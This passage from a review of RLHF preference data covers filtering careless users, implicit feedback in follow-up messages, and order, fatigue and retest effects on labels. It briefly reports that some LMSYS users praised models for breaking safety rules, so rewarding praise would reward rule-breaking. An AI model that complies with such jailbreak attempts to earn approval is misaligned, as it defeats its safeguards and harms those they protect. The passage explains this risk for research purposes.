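| UltraFeedback | 80% attentive, 20% mostly random | 63% | 67% |
| UltraFeedback | Attentiveness varies continuously | 58% | 64% |
| HelpSteer3 | 80% attentive, 20% mostly random | 67% | 73% |
| HelpSteer3 | Attentiveness varies continuously | 67% | 68% |

Filtering raised the win rate by up to six percentage points, even though it discarded a fifth of the users. The gain depended on the difference in strength between the two models. With a μ of 0.98, the win rate rose from 58% to 64%, and with a μ of 0.74 it rose from 60% to 64%. With two equally strong models it stayed at 59%. Selecting users by their true attentiveness, which is known only in a simulation, gave 67% each time.

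These results show that the algorithm can find users who click at random when all the attentive users share one taste, as they do in the simulation, where the same reward model makes every careful choice. Real users have different tastes. Suppose the stronger model writes long, thorough answers that 74% of people prefer, and the weaker one writes short answers. A careful user who likes brevity might choose each model half the time, and the formula would give them an attentiveness of zero. Another careful user might choose the weaker model 70% of the time, which is a clear and consistent preference, but they would also get zero because the scale goes no lower. Removing both users would make the remaining labels agree more with one another but represent fewer people.

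Developers also need to know μ, the rate at which an attentive user chooses the stronger model, before they can use the method. A user who chooses the stronger model 60% of the time could be fully attentive if μ is 0.6, or choosing mostly at random if μ is 1. Cai and Li suggest estimating μ by having engineers or language experts label a few dozen pairs. In effect, the developer then treats users as attentive when they favour the stronger model about as often as its experts do. This resembles OpenAI's screening of InstructGPT contractors for agreement with its researchers, and has the same weakness.

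For most of their analysis, Cai and Li assume that μ is the same for every user. But someone who asks only easy questions, which both models answer well, will choose each model about half the time even if they read carefully. Cai and Li propose grouping similar users or taking their prompts into account. That would help when users ask about different subjects, but two people who ask identical questions can still want different answers.

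Many real users would also supply too few labels for the method to work well. With four choices, roughly the Arena average, and a μ of 0.74, a fully attentive user has a 28% chance of choosing the stronger model no more than twice, while one who chooses at random has a 31% chance of choosing it at least three times. No threshold separates the two well with so few choices, though the method could still work for people who vote often.

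*Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024) identifies a similar problem on Arena, where a careless vote often looks the same as a considered vote between two answers that are hard to separate. The paper suggests looking for careless users by comparing each person's ranking of models with other people's. This could also flag careful people with unusual tastes, but with enough votes their rankings should stay consistent, unlike those of someone voting at random. Reading times would also provide evidence of care that doesn't depend on which answer the person chose.

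Even careful choices can be hard to interpret. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) studies about 137,000 French votes on Compar:IA, a government-backed comparison site. It also discusses an earlier attempt to adjust Arena's rankings for answer length and formatting. The adjustment changed the rankings but could not show whether voters had been swayed by style or had chosen answers that really were clearer.

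### Reading the next message

Users who never click or vote may still show what they thought of a response in their next message. They might thank the model, rephrase the request, point out a mistake, explain how to fix it, or ask for something that was missing. The product already stores these messages, but someone has to decide whether each one is feedback. For example, "Could you label the y-axis?" may be a complaint about the first chart or a new request.

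In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) looked for feedback in user messages from two public collections. The LMSYS collection comes from Chatbot Arena, where people go to evaluate models. WildChat is closer to everyday use and comes from a free chatbot whose users agreed to share their conversations. The researchers labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations. More than half of these messages contained feedback, most of it negative, and praise was rare. Only people who continue a conversation can give this kind of feedback, and users may leave either because they are satisfied or because they have given up.

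In large datasets, a language model has to find the feedback. Liu and colleagues compared GPT-4o-mini's labels with their own on the fully labelled conversations. About 61% of the messages the model marked as feedback were actually feedback, and it found only 36% of all the feedback. Labels made this way therefore reflect the model's mistakes as well as the user's judgement.

Praise was an unreliable guide to quality. In WildChat, the prompts that led to praise were better written than average, perhaps because users were thanking the model for handling a demanding request. But in LMSYS, they were the worst written. Many came from people who were trying to get the model to break its safety rules and praised it for complying so that it would continue. A developer that rewarded all praised answers would therefore also reward the model for breaking those rules.

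Liu and colleagues then tested whether users' complaints could help improve a model. They had GPT-4o-mini write new answers, either from the original request alone or from the request and the user's complaint, and trained two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on these answers. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 short questions, training on complaint-informed answers beat training on new answers to randomly chosen requests in three of four comparisons. On WildBench, which has longer and more complex requests, it did worse in all four. With Mistral and WildChat data, for example, it scored 31.8 on WildBench, compared with 56.2 for training on new answers to random requests.

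They suggest that learning from complaints may teach a model to look for unspoken wishes, which could hurt performance when the instructions are already precise. They also tried KTO, using only whether the feedback was positive or negative. KTO improved Mistral in most comparisons but lowered Vicuna's WildBench score with both collections.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that results like these partly reflect poor judging. A language model graded both benchmarks in Liu and colleagues' study, and a judge that isn't shown the user's complaint may not detect that a new answer fixes the problem. This fits Liu and colleagues' own data, in which a reward model preferred answers written using the user's complaint over fresh ones 48% of the time when it was shown the complaint, but only 19% of the time when it wasn't.

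Don-Yehiya and colleagues had models revise answers that real users had complained about, with and without seeing the complaints. They first removed feedback that applied only to the person who gave it, such as a remark that a requested pasta recipe should be vegan. A language model judged that only 48% of the feedback would apply to everyone who asked the same question. For that 48%, seeing the complaint raised the share of problems solved from 70% to 89% with a larger model and from 26% to 53% with a smaller one. When only the revision made with the complaint solved the problem, a separate judge preferred that revision 34% of the time for the larger model and 54% for the smaller.

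These figures come from a language model's judgements of whether each revision had solved the problem. On the real complaints, those judgements agreed only weakly with human checks (a kappa of 0.24). The test also favours revisions made with the complaint in view, because it measures whether they addressed the complaint. The evidence is firmer for errors the researchers planted, where agreement with human checks was 0.81. For those errors, showing the models the feedback raised the larger model's success rate from 86% to 96% and the smaller one's from 43% to 78%.

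Feedback can therefore help a model improve an answer it has already given, but Don-Yehiya and colleagues did not train a model on the improved answers, so they haven't shown that this would help it with new questions. The users who had complained were best placed to judge the revisions, but neither team could ask them because both worked from old transcripts.

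## How judgements change within a session

A person who judges fifty pairs of answers in one sitting may apply a different standard to the last pair than to the first. They may have learned the task, grown tired, or reacted to the answers they had just read.

Labellers who are still learning give early labels that differ from their later ones, and they get faster, sharply at first and then hardly at all. Tired labellers also speed up, but their labels should change late in the session. They may give the same label many times in a row or rely more on features they can see at a glance, such as length. Carry-over is the effect of one item on the judgement of the next, as when a mediocre answer looks worse straight after an excellent one. It can happen at any point in a session and creates a correlation between neighbouring labels that isn't due to the items themselves.

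Most of the evidence comes from other labelling tasks, especially labelling tweets. Judging a tweet takes seconds, but comparing two long answers can take minutes, so findings about "the first 25 items" may not apply directly to preference data.

### Learning the task

Räbiger, Saygın and Spiliopoulou (2018), in *How Does Tweet Difficulty Affect Labeling Performance of Annotators?*, studied labels that 44 computer science students in Germany and Turkey gave to tweets about a 2016 US presidential debate. The students marked each tweet as relevant or irrelevant, then factual or not, then positive or negative. The time they needed per tweet fell over roughly the first 25 tweets and then levelled off. The researchers therefore compared each student's first 25 labels with the next 25, and ignored later ones because the data contained possible signs of fatigue.

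Räbiger and colleagues trained small predictors on some of a student's labels and checked how well these predicted the student's other labels. They expected labels on easy tweets to be more reliable, and so better to learn from. Among the later labels, predictors trained on easy tweets predicted better in 36 of 54 combinations of settings, those trained on difficult tweets did so in 6, and the rest tied. Among the early labels, predictors trained on easy tweets did better only 13 times and those trained on difficult tweets 10 times. The researchers suspect that the early labels were noisy enough to hide the difference. The 54 comparisons reuse the same students and tweets, so they are weaker evidence than 54 independent comparisons would be.

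If comparing answers has an early phase of similar length, it would cover under 1% of the labels from an InstructGPT contractor and almost every vote from a typical Arena visitor, who votes fewer than four times. But a contractor might go through it again each morning. Räbiger and colleagues expect that people don't repeat the early phase after a short break between sessions, but they did not test this.

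### Why speed is weak evidence of fatigue

Henley and Piorkowski (2024) remark in the conclusion of *Supporting Annotators with Affordances for Efficiently Labeling Conversational Data* that people began to show signs of fatigue after an hour, but they give no measurement to support this. Ten employees of a technology company labelled messages between customers and a chatbot in two 25-minute blocks, using a spreadsheet for one and a new tool for the other. Nobody labelled for a full hour, although the session lasted about 75 minutes with training and questionnaires. Everyone completed more labels in the second block, whichever tool they used. Henley and Piorkowski took this as a sign of learning, but people taking less care could also explain the increase.

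In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) recorded speed and agreement as three students labelled the sentiment of 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa. The typical gap between one label and the next fell from about 20 seconds in training to under 9 seconds by the sixth batch. The largest speed-up came between the first and second batches, while agreement held steady. Agreement fell most sharply between the fourth and fifth batches, from a kappa of 0.82 to 0.64, after speed had levelled off. The work took weeks, so it does not describe a single session, but it shows that speed and agreement can change independently.

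The students also began to give the same label more often in a row, most clearly two of the three. Average runs grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 labels to between 1.7 and 1.9, which Abdulmumin and colleagues consider consistent with labelling on autopilot. Runs also depend on the mix of items, however. If labels occur in random order in proportions p₁, p₂ and so on, then:

average run length = 1 / (1 − (p₁² + p₂² + …))

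The final dataset is about 15% positive, 42% negative and 43% neutral, which gives an average run of 1.6. In a batch with only 5% positive tweets and the rest split evenly, a careful labeller would average 1.8. A rise of this size could therefore come from the tweets. For preference labels, a developer can randomise which answer appears on the left. A careful labeller's choices of side then have an average run of 2 whatever the answers are like, so someone who clicks "left" fifteen times in a row stands out.

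### Screen layout and the second half of a task

In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) tested how the layout of a task changes labels. They recruited 917 people in the United States to label tweets for hate speech and for offensive language. Each person was randomly assigned one of five layouts and saw up to 50 tweets. All five layouts used the same 3,000 tweets.

| Layout | Hate speech | Offensive language |
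|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 26.8% | 51.6% |
| Each tweet: hate speech, then offence | 29.6% | 58.8% |
| Each tweet: offence, then hate speech | 28.2% | 58.5% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all again for offence | 33.5% | 54.4% |
| All tweets for offence, then all again for hate speech | 31.8% | 59.0% |

People applied each of the two categories least often when they answered on one screen. They may have ticked one box and moved on, or they may have thought harder about the difference between the categories. Kern and colleagues could not tell which.

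The last two layouts come closest to a test of fatigue, because people answered each question in either the first or the second half of the task. They marked 59.0% of tweets as offensive in the first half and 54.4% in the second. For hate speech, the share fell from 33.5% to 31.8%. Some of the fall in hate speech may come from question order rather than tiredness, since the share also dropped, from 29.6% to 28.2%, when people answered the hate speech question second for each tweet. For offence, the order of the questions within a tweet made almost no difference, so it doesn't explain the 4.6-point fall between halves.

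Fatigue might explain the change in judgements, but people in the second half were also rereading tweets they had already judged. Someone who has just gone through 50 tweets looking for hate speech may find mere rudeness less striking. Kern and colleagues suggested that fatigue caused the weaker results from these two layouts, but said they had not yet tested for it.

They then trained BERT, an older language model often used for classification, on the labels from each layout. On a test set that mixed all five layouts, the model trained on one-screen labels detected offensive language with a balanced accuracy of 77.2%, compared with 79.2% to 80.2% for the others. Balanced accuracy is the average of a model's accuracy on offensive tweets and on the rest. Models did no better on test labels from their own layout than on labels from other layouts, so a developer could not have detected the effect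 by comparing those scores.

In an earlier experiment by Beck and colleagues (2022), which Kern and colleagues describe, people marked 46.6% of tweets as hate speech when that question came first and 39.3% when it came second. This drop of 7.3 points is about five times the one in the later experiment, so two studies of the same task can find order effects of very different sizes. The order of MultiPref's questions about helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness might matter too, but researchers can't use the tweet studies to correct for it. The human results also don't predict how language models label, since *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (2026) found that task design changed the labels of seven models by different amounts and in different directions.

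### Carry-over from one item to the next

In *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017) looked for carry-over in several older datasets. They tested whether a crowdworker's previous label helped predict the current one after accounting for the current item's expert label or its average label from many workers.

In two tasks with only two possible labels, people tended to switch from the label they had just given. One task asked whether one sentence followed from another, and the second asked which of two events happened first. Among the more accurate workers, the odds of giving a label were about 16% lower in the first task and 43% lower in the second when they had just given that label rather than the other one. People may expect short sequences to be balanced, and so lean towards "false" after one "true". They may also judge each item by contrast with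 the last.

Scores for machine translations moved in the opposite direction. Workers using a 100-point scale tended to score a translation higher when it followed a good one than when it followed a bad one, perhaps because they used the previous score as a starting point. This difference was 0.18 standard deviations for a single worker's scores. It was still 0.12 after averaging the scores of 15 workers, because they had all seen the translations in the same order.

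The influence of one score on the next also shrank as people worked. For the more reliable workers, the coefficient linking consecutive scores fell from 0.044 in the first third of a 100-item task to 0.015 in the last third. Mathur and colleagues think the workers were getting used to the scale. An item's position in the task did not significantly predict its score, so there is no clear sign of drift over the 100 items in these data. In ratings of emotion in news headlines, carry-over disappeared once the researchers removed unreliable workers. Workers in that task rated six other things between scores for the same emotion, which may have weakened any link.

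*Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) gives a more recent example of contrast. After scoring several highly subjective texts in a row, one annotator felt more sensitive to objectivity and gave the following texts lower subjectivity scores. The paper also cites a 2024 study by Beck and colleagues as evidence of order effects in hate speech labelling.

There is some reason to expect that the answers a labeller has already read affect their later preference labels. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people often construct preferences on the spot from cues in their surroundings. The last few answers a labeller read are an obvious cue. Comparing two answers may reduce this effect somewhat. *Analysis of Pleasantness Evoked by Various Airborne Ultrasound Tactile Stimuli* (2023), a study of touch, argues that people rely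 less on earlier items when they can concentrate on the two in front of them.

In the Bradley–Terry model, comparing two answers protects against carry-over only when it affects both equally. Suppose A scores 3 and B scores 2, so that a labeller prefers A 73% of the time. If an excellent pair just before makes both answers seem 0.5 worse, the gap stays at 1 and the preference does not change. But if the labeller has just read three bloated answers and lost patience with length, and only A loses 0.5 because it is longer, the gap halves and the preference for A falls to 62%. Thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings and single scores lack even this partial protection, because the person judges one answer against whatever standard they have in mind.

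### Position in session for comparisons of model answers

Published studies of preference labels rarely record when in a session each label was made. *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (Du, 2025) appears to be the only one that reports a decline over session time, and its evidence is weak. Fifteen professional annotators, in three groups of five, compared answers by choosing one, using a five-point scale, or setting sliders for how much they supported and opposed each answer. Du reports that quality fell by 0.08 an hour with the simple choice, 0.06 with the scale and 0.03 with the sliders.

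The paper does not define quality or give the session length or a margin of error for these rates. If quality runs from 0 to 1, a loss of 0.08 an hour would total 0.64 over an eight-hour day, so the rate presumably cannot hold for that long. With five people in each group, one person who tired quickly could also account for much of the difference between methods, which favours the sliders Du proposes.

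Other researchers have had to assume the size of the effect or treat it as a possibility. Mortágua (2025), in *Improving Annotator Selection in Active Learning*, simulated labellers whose performance worsened by 2% or 4% with fatigue. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers whether changes in a labeller's state during the work systematically distort preference labels, and proposes a way to audit for this.

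### Random order

Even a complete record of each judgement's position in the session would be hard to interpret if the items changed during the session. Suppose a labeller picks the longer answer 60% of the time in the morning and 45% in the afternoon. They may have lost patience with long answers, or the afternoon's long answers may have contained more padding. If the developer shuffles the pairs, padded answers are equally likely at any hour, so a consistent change across many labellers must come from the labellers themselves.

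Each labeller also needs a separate order. If everyone sees the same shuffled list, the eightieth pair is the same for all of them, so researchers cannot separate the effect of its position from the effect of its content. Mathur and colleagues also recommend separate orders to reduce carry-over, because each item then follows different items for different people and the effects tend to cancel out in the average. Most of InstructGPT's data has only one label per pair, which leaves nothing to average, but shuffling still stops carry-over from consistently favouring one kind of answer.

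In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two annotators read passages from research papers in random order and marked each as annoying or not. One annotator's rate of "annoying" labels settled after the first fifth of the work, as one would expect from learning. The other annotator's rate stayed flat within each batch but jumped between batches.

*SIPO* (2025), which compares images from different image generators, gave each group of annotators 200 comparisons in a separate random order, allowed breaks, and discarded the responses of people who nearly always picked the same side. These steps may well have reduced the effects of fatigue, but the study does not report whether choices changed between the first comparison and the last.

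### A user's session

Users give few judgements in a visit, so they are unlikely to tire of judging, but their judgements still depend on one another because they belong to the same conversation. Someone planning a holiday might see two itineraries and choose the one with cheap hostels. That itinerary becomes the context for the next turn, so both of the next answers will probably assume a small budget. The user never sees what would have followed from the other itinerary. When a labeller moves from a recipe to a coding question, their first choice doesn't affect the second pair of answers. Anthropic's crowdworkers, however, held conversations as paid work, so they were in much the same position as users.

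A reward model can learn some of this dependence because the stored prompt normally includes the earlier turns. The prompt does not include other conversations from the same visit or the answers the user rejected, which may also have shaped what they expected next. For labellers, the record usually leaves out the item they judged just before.

*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) gives a rough idea of how experience can shift a later choice. In its experiment, some participants who wanted to talk to an AI talked to a person instead, and some who wanted a person talked to an AI. Both groups became more likely to choose the kind of partner they had talked to. The choice was about whom to talk to, so the result doesn't show that one good answer changes how people judge the next.

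Users can also leave partway through a conversation, which changes who gives the later feedback. Suppose 60 easily pleased users approve of 80% of answers and 40 demanding users approve of 40%. Approval on the first turn is 64%. If 6 of the easily pleased users and 20 of the demanding ones then leave, approval among the rest is 69%, even though no user's standards have changed. *Worth the Wait?* (2026) found that users of the free chatbot behind WildChat were less likely to continue when heavy traffic slowed its replies, so server load can affect who remains.

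The same paper shows that the way an answer is delivered can change how people judge it, even when the words stay the same. On Compar:IA, some visitors saw, at random, either a freshly generated answer or a fast replay of a stored one. For identical text, a fast replay roughly halved the share of decisive wins, yet voters explained their choices in terms of content. If replies speed up or slow down during a visit, a user's feedback could shift for that reason alone.

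Developers cannot shuffle a user's questions to separate these effects, because later questions depend on earlier answers and are often more specific. They can randomise the turn at which the product asks for a comparison, so that requests don't always follow a long exchange or a failed answer. Later turns would still contain different questions, and only from the users who stayed.

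## How judgements change between sessions

A person who judges the same pair of answers on Monday and again on Thursday may choose differently. The change could be random or part of a gradual shift in their judgement. Fatigue should mostly lift overnight, but a change in the person's standards may last into later sessions.

Retest agreement, the share of pairs judged the same way both times, cannot separate random changes from drift. Suppose someone judges 100 pairs, each with a long and a short answer, and changes 30 choices the second time. Retest agreement is 70% whichever answers the changes favour. If 15 changes favour the long answer and 15 the short one, the person is inconsistent but has not drifted. If 28 of the 30 favour the short answer, the person has probably drifted towards short answers.

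### A three-day retest

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) tests whether people prefer a chatbot's answers when the model can use stored facts about them, and it includes a direct retest of preference labels. Participants recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research, compared pairs of answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. One answer in each pair drew on the participant's own profile and the other did not. Although the participants were paid, they knew why they had asked each question, as ordinary users do, so a wrong guess about someone else's intentions cannot explain their changes of mind.

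Three days later, ten participants judged the same pairs of answers again without seeing their earlier choices. They favoured the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons (68.0%). When they had first called one answer much better, they favoured it again in 34 of 46 cases (73.9%). When they had called it slightly better, they favoured it again in 17 of 29 (58.6%), not far above the 50% expected by chance.

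A simple model shows what 68% implies about a single label. Suppose that in every pair a person has a favoured answer and picks it with probability p, independently each time. Two choices match if the person picks the favourite twice or the other answer twice:

p² + (1 − p)² = 0.68

The solution is p = 0.8, because 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68. So a person with only a one-in-five chance of going against their usual preference each time will contradict themselves on about a third of repeats. In the Bradley–Terry model, this corresponds to a score gap of 1.39. The same calculation gives a p of about 0.85 for the strong preferences and 0.71 for the slight ones.

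The 0.8 depends on assuming that every pair is equally hard. If participants were certain about 36% of pairs and chose at random on the rest, their choices would also match 68% of the time. In that case, nearly two-thirds of the labels would contain no information about what the person prefers. Telling these two explanations apart would take at least four rounds of judgements, because with three rounds, all the choices would match on 52% of pairs under either explanation.

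The scale also included "about the same", and *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* counts agreement only when a participant preferred the same answer both times. A person who moved from a slight preference to a tie would presumably count as disagreeing, even without reversing their choice. In the main study, 18% of judgements were ties. If a similar share of the 75 repeats, 14, were ties, participants would have preferred the same answer both times in 51 of the remaining 61 comparisons, and p would rise to about 0.91.

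The sample is also small. Even if the 75 comparisons were independent, a 95% interval for retest agreement would run from about 57% to 77%, which puts p between 0.68 and 0.87. They aren't fully independent, because each person supplied seven or eight on average. If eight people agreed with themselves 72.5% of the time, two others clicking at random would lower the overall figure to 68%. The difference between strong and slight preferences is also uncertain. If strength made no difference, chance would produce a gap that large about one time in six.

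The researchers nevertheless dropped the slight preferences when they tested their reward model, which left 291 pairs. The model predicted 72.8% of those choices. If p is about 0.85 for strong preferences, even a model that always picked the participant's favourite would predict only about 85% of the choices, so 85% is a more informative benchmark than 100%.

The 68.0% does not show whether the participants drifted, because it leaves out the direction of the 24 mismatches. If the mismatches were all reversals, a researcher could count how many moved towards the personalised answer and how many away from it. Random changes would produce a split at least as uneven as 18 to 6 about 2% of the time. A smaller drift would be hard to detect with so few people.

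### Identical answers with different scores

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for unstable judgements in data that other researchers had collected. They drew on the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that people's answers to some political questions barely predicted their answers to the same questions later. Many people seemed to answer without having an opinion, which researchers call a non-attitude.

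PRISM is a dataset in which people chat with language models and score the answers on a 100-point scale. Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which the same person had given different scores to the same answer from the same model to the same prompt. The scores differed by 35 points on average. One person who wrote "Hello" to a model scored the same routine greeting 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

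The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences, where a person could reasonably weigh an answer's merits differently each time. For example, one person gave scores of 87 and 54 to the same neutral reply from a model about whether Kanye West is a good role model. They may have found it balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other. Four cases looked like confusion about the task, and one looked like a real but unsettled opinion.

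The researchers classified all 18 cases involving greetings and similar small talk as non-attitudes, but they used the type of content to help decide the category, so this result is less informative than it seems. The person who scored "Hi there!" three different ways may have had no opinion about it, or may have been trying out the scale or scoring the whole conversation.

These 44 cases can't show how often people contradict themselves, because Ghafouri and colleagues selected only cases where the scores differed by at least 15 points. The 44 could have come from 50 repeats or from 5,000.

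The cases also probably do not show changes between sessions. Ghafouri and colleagues describe them as a test of consistency over time, but do not report how much time separated the scores. Some of the prompts make sense only at one point in a particular conversation, such as one that begins "I disagree" and says that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person. Someone is unlikely to have typed that again on another day and received the same reply from the model. The model may have produced the same text twice for one message, and the person may have scored both copies within seconds. If so, the scores are strikingly inconsistent, but they are not evidence of how judgements change between sessions.

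Ghafouri and colleagues also give two very different rates of inconsistency for PRISM. Of the 683 candidate pairs, 136 (19.9%) had scores at least 15 points apart, but they report a rate of 56.4% for the median person. Both figures could be right for the same data if a few people supplied most of the pairs. Suppose one person has 80 pairs and is inconsistent on 8, while two others have 10 pairs each and are inconsistent on 6 each. The pooled rate is 20%, but the median person's rate is 60%.

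A difference in the underlying data is a more likely explanation. In an appendix to the paper, 54.9% of a much larger pool of 43,933 PRISM pairs are inconsistent, which is close to the median. According to the appendix, earlier drafts reported that only 26.55% of PRISM's annotators had any inconsistent pair. If that was true of the smaller pool, its median would be zero. In PluriHarms, the other dataset in the paper, the pooled rate and the median are close, at 35.7% and 36.7%.

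The larger pool seems to match pairs by their prompts and let the answers differ. A person who scored a good answer 80 and a bad answer to the same question 40 would then count as inconsistent, although the purpose of the task is to tell good answers from bad ones. Inconsistency is also about as common for loosely similar prompts (54.0%) as for identical ones (54.8%), as one would expect if the scores differed because the answers did. Even in the smaller pool, only 65 of the 136 pairs had identical answers. The 56.4% is therefore a poor estimate of how often people change their minds.

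### One request in two wordings

In PluriHarms, 100 people scored how harmful prompts were, from 0 to 100. Nobody scored the same prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues looked at how people scored prompts that were close in meaning. They considered three pairs to be the same request in different words.

| Request | Average score, first wording | Average score, second wording | People whose scores differed by over 30 |
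|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding a reactor's safety controls | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24.2% |

The last two requests show the difference between random and directional change. More than a fifth of people gave the two app prompts very different scores, but their changes cancelled out, so the averages stayed almost the same. About as many did so for the reactor prompts, but the average fell by 15 points. Collecting more scores would give a reliable average for the app request, but for the reactor request it would only measure the effect of the wording more precisely.

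The comparison depends on the prompts being equivalent, which a single researcher judged them to be. The first reactor prompt is a request for ways to override control systems while ignoring alarms. The second is a request for a plan to maximise power output while suppressing automatic shutdown, which may sound more like reckless engineering than sabotage. Because the two wordings were different items, the test measures sensitivity to phrasing and provides little evidence about changes over time.

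Ghafouri and colleagues also report that filtering out highly inconsistent annotators changes the majority verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of prompts. Their measure of inconsistency for this analysis does not use repeats either:

inconsistency = (variance of a person's scores within one harm theme) / (variance expected from the same number of that person's scores, chosen at random)

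A ratio near 1 means that a person's scores vary as much within a theme, such as self-harm or privacy, as they do in general. People whose inconsistency was below the median rated prompts 13.2 points higher for harm, on average, than the rest did. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that unstable judgements tend to be permissive, so averaging would not remove the error.

Another explanation is that filtering on this measure could remove people who make finer distinctions and keep those who treat a whole topic as harmful. That would raise the average harm score even if everyone's judgement were stable. For example, one person might score three self-harm prompts 90, 95 and 100, while another scores them 20, 60 and 100 because one prompt asks about warning signs and another asks for instructions. The second person would tend to have the higher ratio, but might give the same scores a week later.

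The 18.6% is also hard to reconcile with the paper's appendix, where Ghafouri and colleagues simulated repeatedly drawing five annotators per prompt and taking the majority verdict. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. If the dataset has about 150 prompts, the 17 prompts are about 11% of it, and the two counts together are roughly 18.6%.

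Age, education, politics and psychological traits explained almost none of the variation between people, so a developer could not easily screen for whatever the ratio measures when hiring.

### Agreement over seven batches

In the Setswana tweet study, which covered about ten weeks of labelling, Abdulmumin and colleagues found that agreement among the three students fell from a kappa of 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh and last. They calculated kappa on the assumption that people choosing at random from the five labels would match 20% of the time. On that basis, two students gave the same label to about 94% of tweets in the first batch and 68% in the last.

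There is little sign that later tweets were harder to judge. Agreement was nearly the same for short and long tweets, and whether or not language-detection software ranked Setswana as a tweet's most likely language. These are crude measures of difficulty, since even a short tweet can be hard to judge if it is ironic.

Abdulmumin and colleagues found that timing predicted agreement better than anything else they examined. The table groups tweets by how much time passed between the first and last students' labels. The final column converts kappa back into the share of matching labels.

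| Time between first and last label | Tweets | Kappa | Matching labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 minute | 901 | 0.98 | 98% |
| 1 to 60 minutes | 120 | 0.80 | 84% |
| 1 hour to 1 day | 386 | 0.80 | 84% |
| Over 1 day | 2,148 | 0.65 | 72% |

They suggest that people who label a tweet at about the same time have similar energy levels and interpret borderline cases the same way, with no sessions in between to shift their standards. If so, a developer could improve agreement by having everyone label a batch on the same day.

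However, the under-a-minute group casts doubt on this explanation. According to Abdulmumin and colleagues, the students worked independently, at times of their own choosing, and could not see one another's labels. Yet for a quarter of the tweets, all three students gave their labels within a minute of one another. Even if they had started together, after 60 tweets a student who took 10 seconds per tweet would be a minute ahead of one who took 11. If the students had drifted apart gradually like this, many tweets would be in the 1-to-60-minute group, but that group has only 120.

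The timing is hard to explain if the students worked separately, so they may have gone through some batches together, waiting for one another before moving on. There is no direct evidence that they talked about the tweets, but if they did, the 98% would partly reflect joint decisions. Leaving out those 901 tweets lowers the overall kappa from 0.76 to about 0.68.

This also affects how to interpret the fall in agreement over the seven batches. The students' labels for a tweet were on average less than a day apart in the first two batches but more than 20 days apart in the seventh, which Abdulmumin and colleagues link to end-of-term deadlines. Agreement may have fallen because the students became less careful, because their standards moved apart, or because they stopped working side by side. The released timestamps make it possible to compare tweets labelled close together and far apart within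 the same batch, which would help distinguish between these explanations.

Even a real fall in agreement would not show which student's judgement had changed. Most disagreements between pairs of students were over whether a tweet was negative or neutral (1,448, compared with 420 over positive or neutral). Agreement would fall if one student gradually began to count grim factual statements as negative, but it would stay high if all three did so together, even though the labels had drifted. Distinguishing these cases would have required the students to label some early tweets again at the end.

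### More stable judgements

Some kinds of judgement change less. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) had eight people score the similarity of pairs of model answers from one to five. The same people later scored some pairs again, after what the researchers call a substantial delay and with the answers in reverse order. They gave the same score in 16 of 24 cases for overall similarity, 18 of 24 for form and 19 of 24 for meaning. All 72 repeat scores were within one point of the original.

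Everyone stayed within one point of their own earlier score, but two different people's scores were that close in only 78% to 84% of comparisons, depending on the question. Some of the disagreement between people must therefore reflect lasting differences in how they judge.

The preferences in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* were less stable, although that study also used a five-point scale. In 12 of the 46 cases where participants first called one answer much better, they no longer preferred it three days later, a shift of at least two steps on the scale. Similarity may be easier to judge consistently because the question is narrower. To say which answer is better, a person has to decide how much accuracy, tone and length matter, and may decide differently on another day.

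*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* comes closer to a test of taste, because its two main annotators marked uses of "rather than" as annoying based only on their own reaction. They labelled 1,000 uses in two batches of 500 on different days. The share that one annotator marked as annoying jumped between batches but did not change within them, which would fit a person who settles on a new standard at the start of each session and keeps to it.

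The contents of the batches changed too. Passages from 2019 papers, which the annotators almost never found annoying, made up 148 of the first 500 items but only 100 of the second. The first batch also had 100 passages from papers that used the phrase most heavily, and the second had none. These differences could have changed the rate even if the annotator's standard had stayed fixed.

The standard itself may also have shifted. The researchers had analysed the first batch before they labelled the second, and one annotator reported that the work had made them better at noticing some uses. The mix of items could have affected their judgements too. The paper cites earlier research in which people applied a category more or less readily depending on how common it was in the sample. A preference labeller might similarly start to mark down smaller faults once a better model no longer produces the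 worst ones.

To check for drift, the researchers showed each annotator 40 early items from each batch again later in the same batch, under new identifiers. These repeats can reveal a change within a batch, but they cannot explain the jump, because no passage appeared in both batches.

In a later set, one annotator gave the same label to all ten hidden repeats. This is encouraging but weak evidence that their judgements were consistent. If one use in ten was annoying, someone labelling at random in those proportions would match on 82% of repeats, and on all ten about 14% of the time.

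### Labellers, models and guidelines that change together

On-policy data makes drift between sessions especially hard to detect. Suppose a company compares its model's answers with a fixed set of human-written answers. Labellers prefer the first version of the model half the time in week one, and the second version 60% of the time in week six. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the score gap between the model's answers and the human-written ones has grown from 0 to 0.41.

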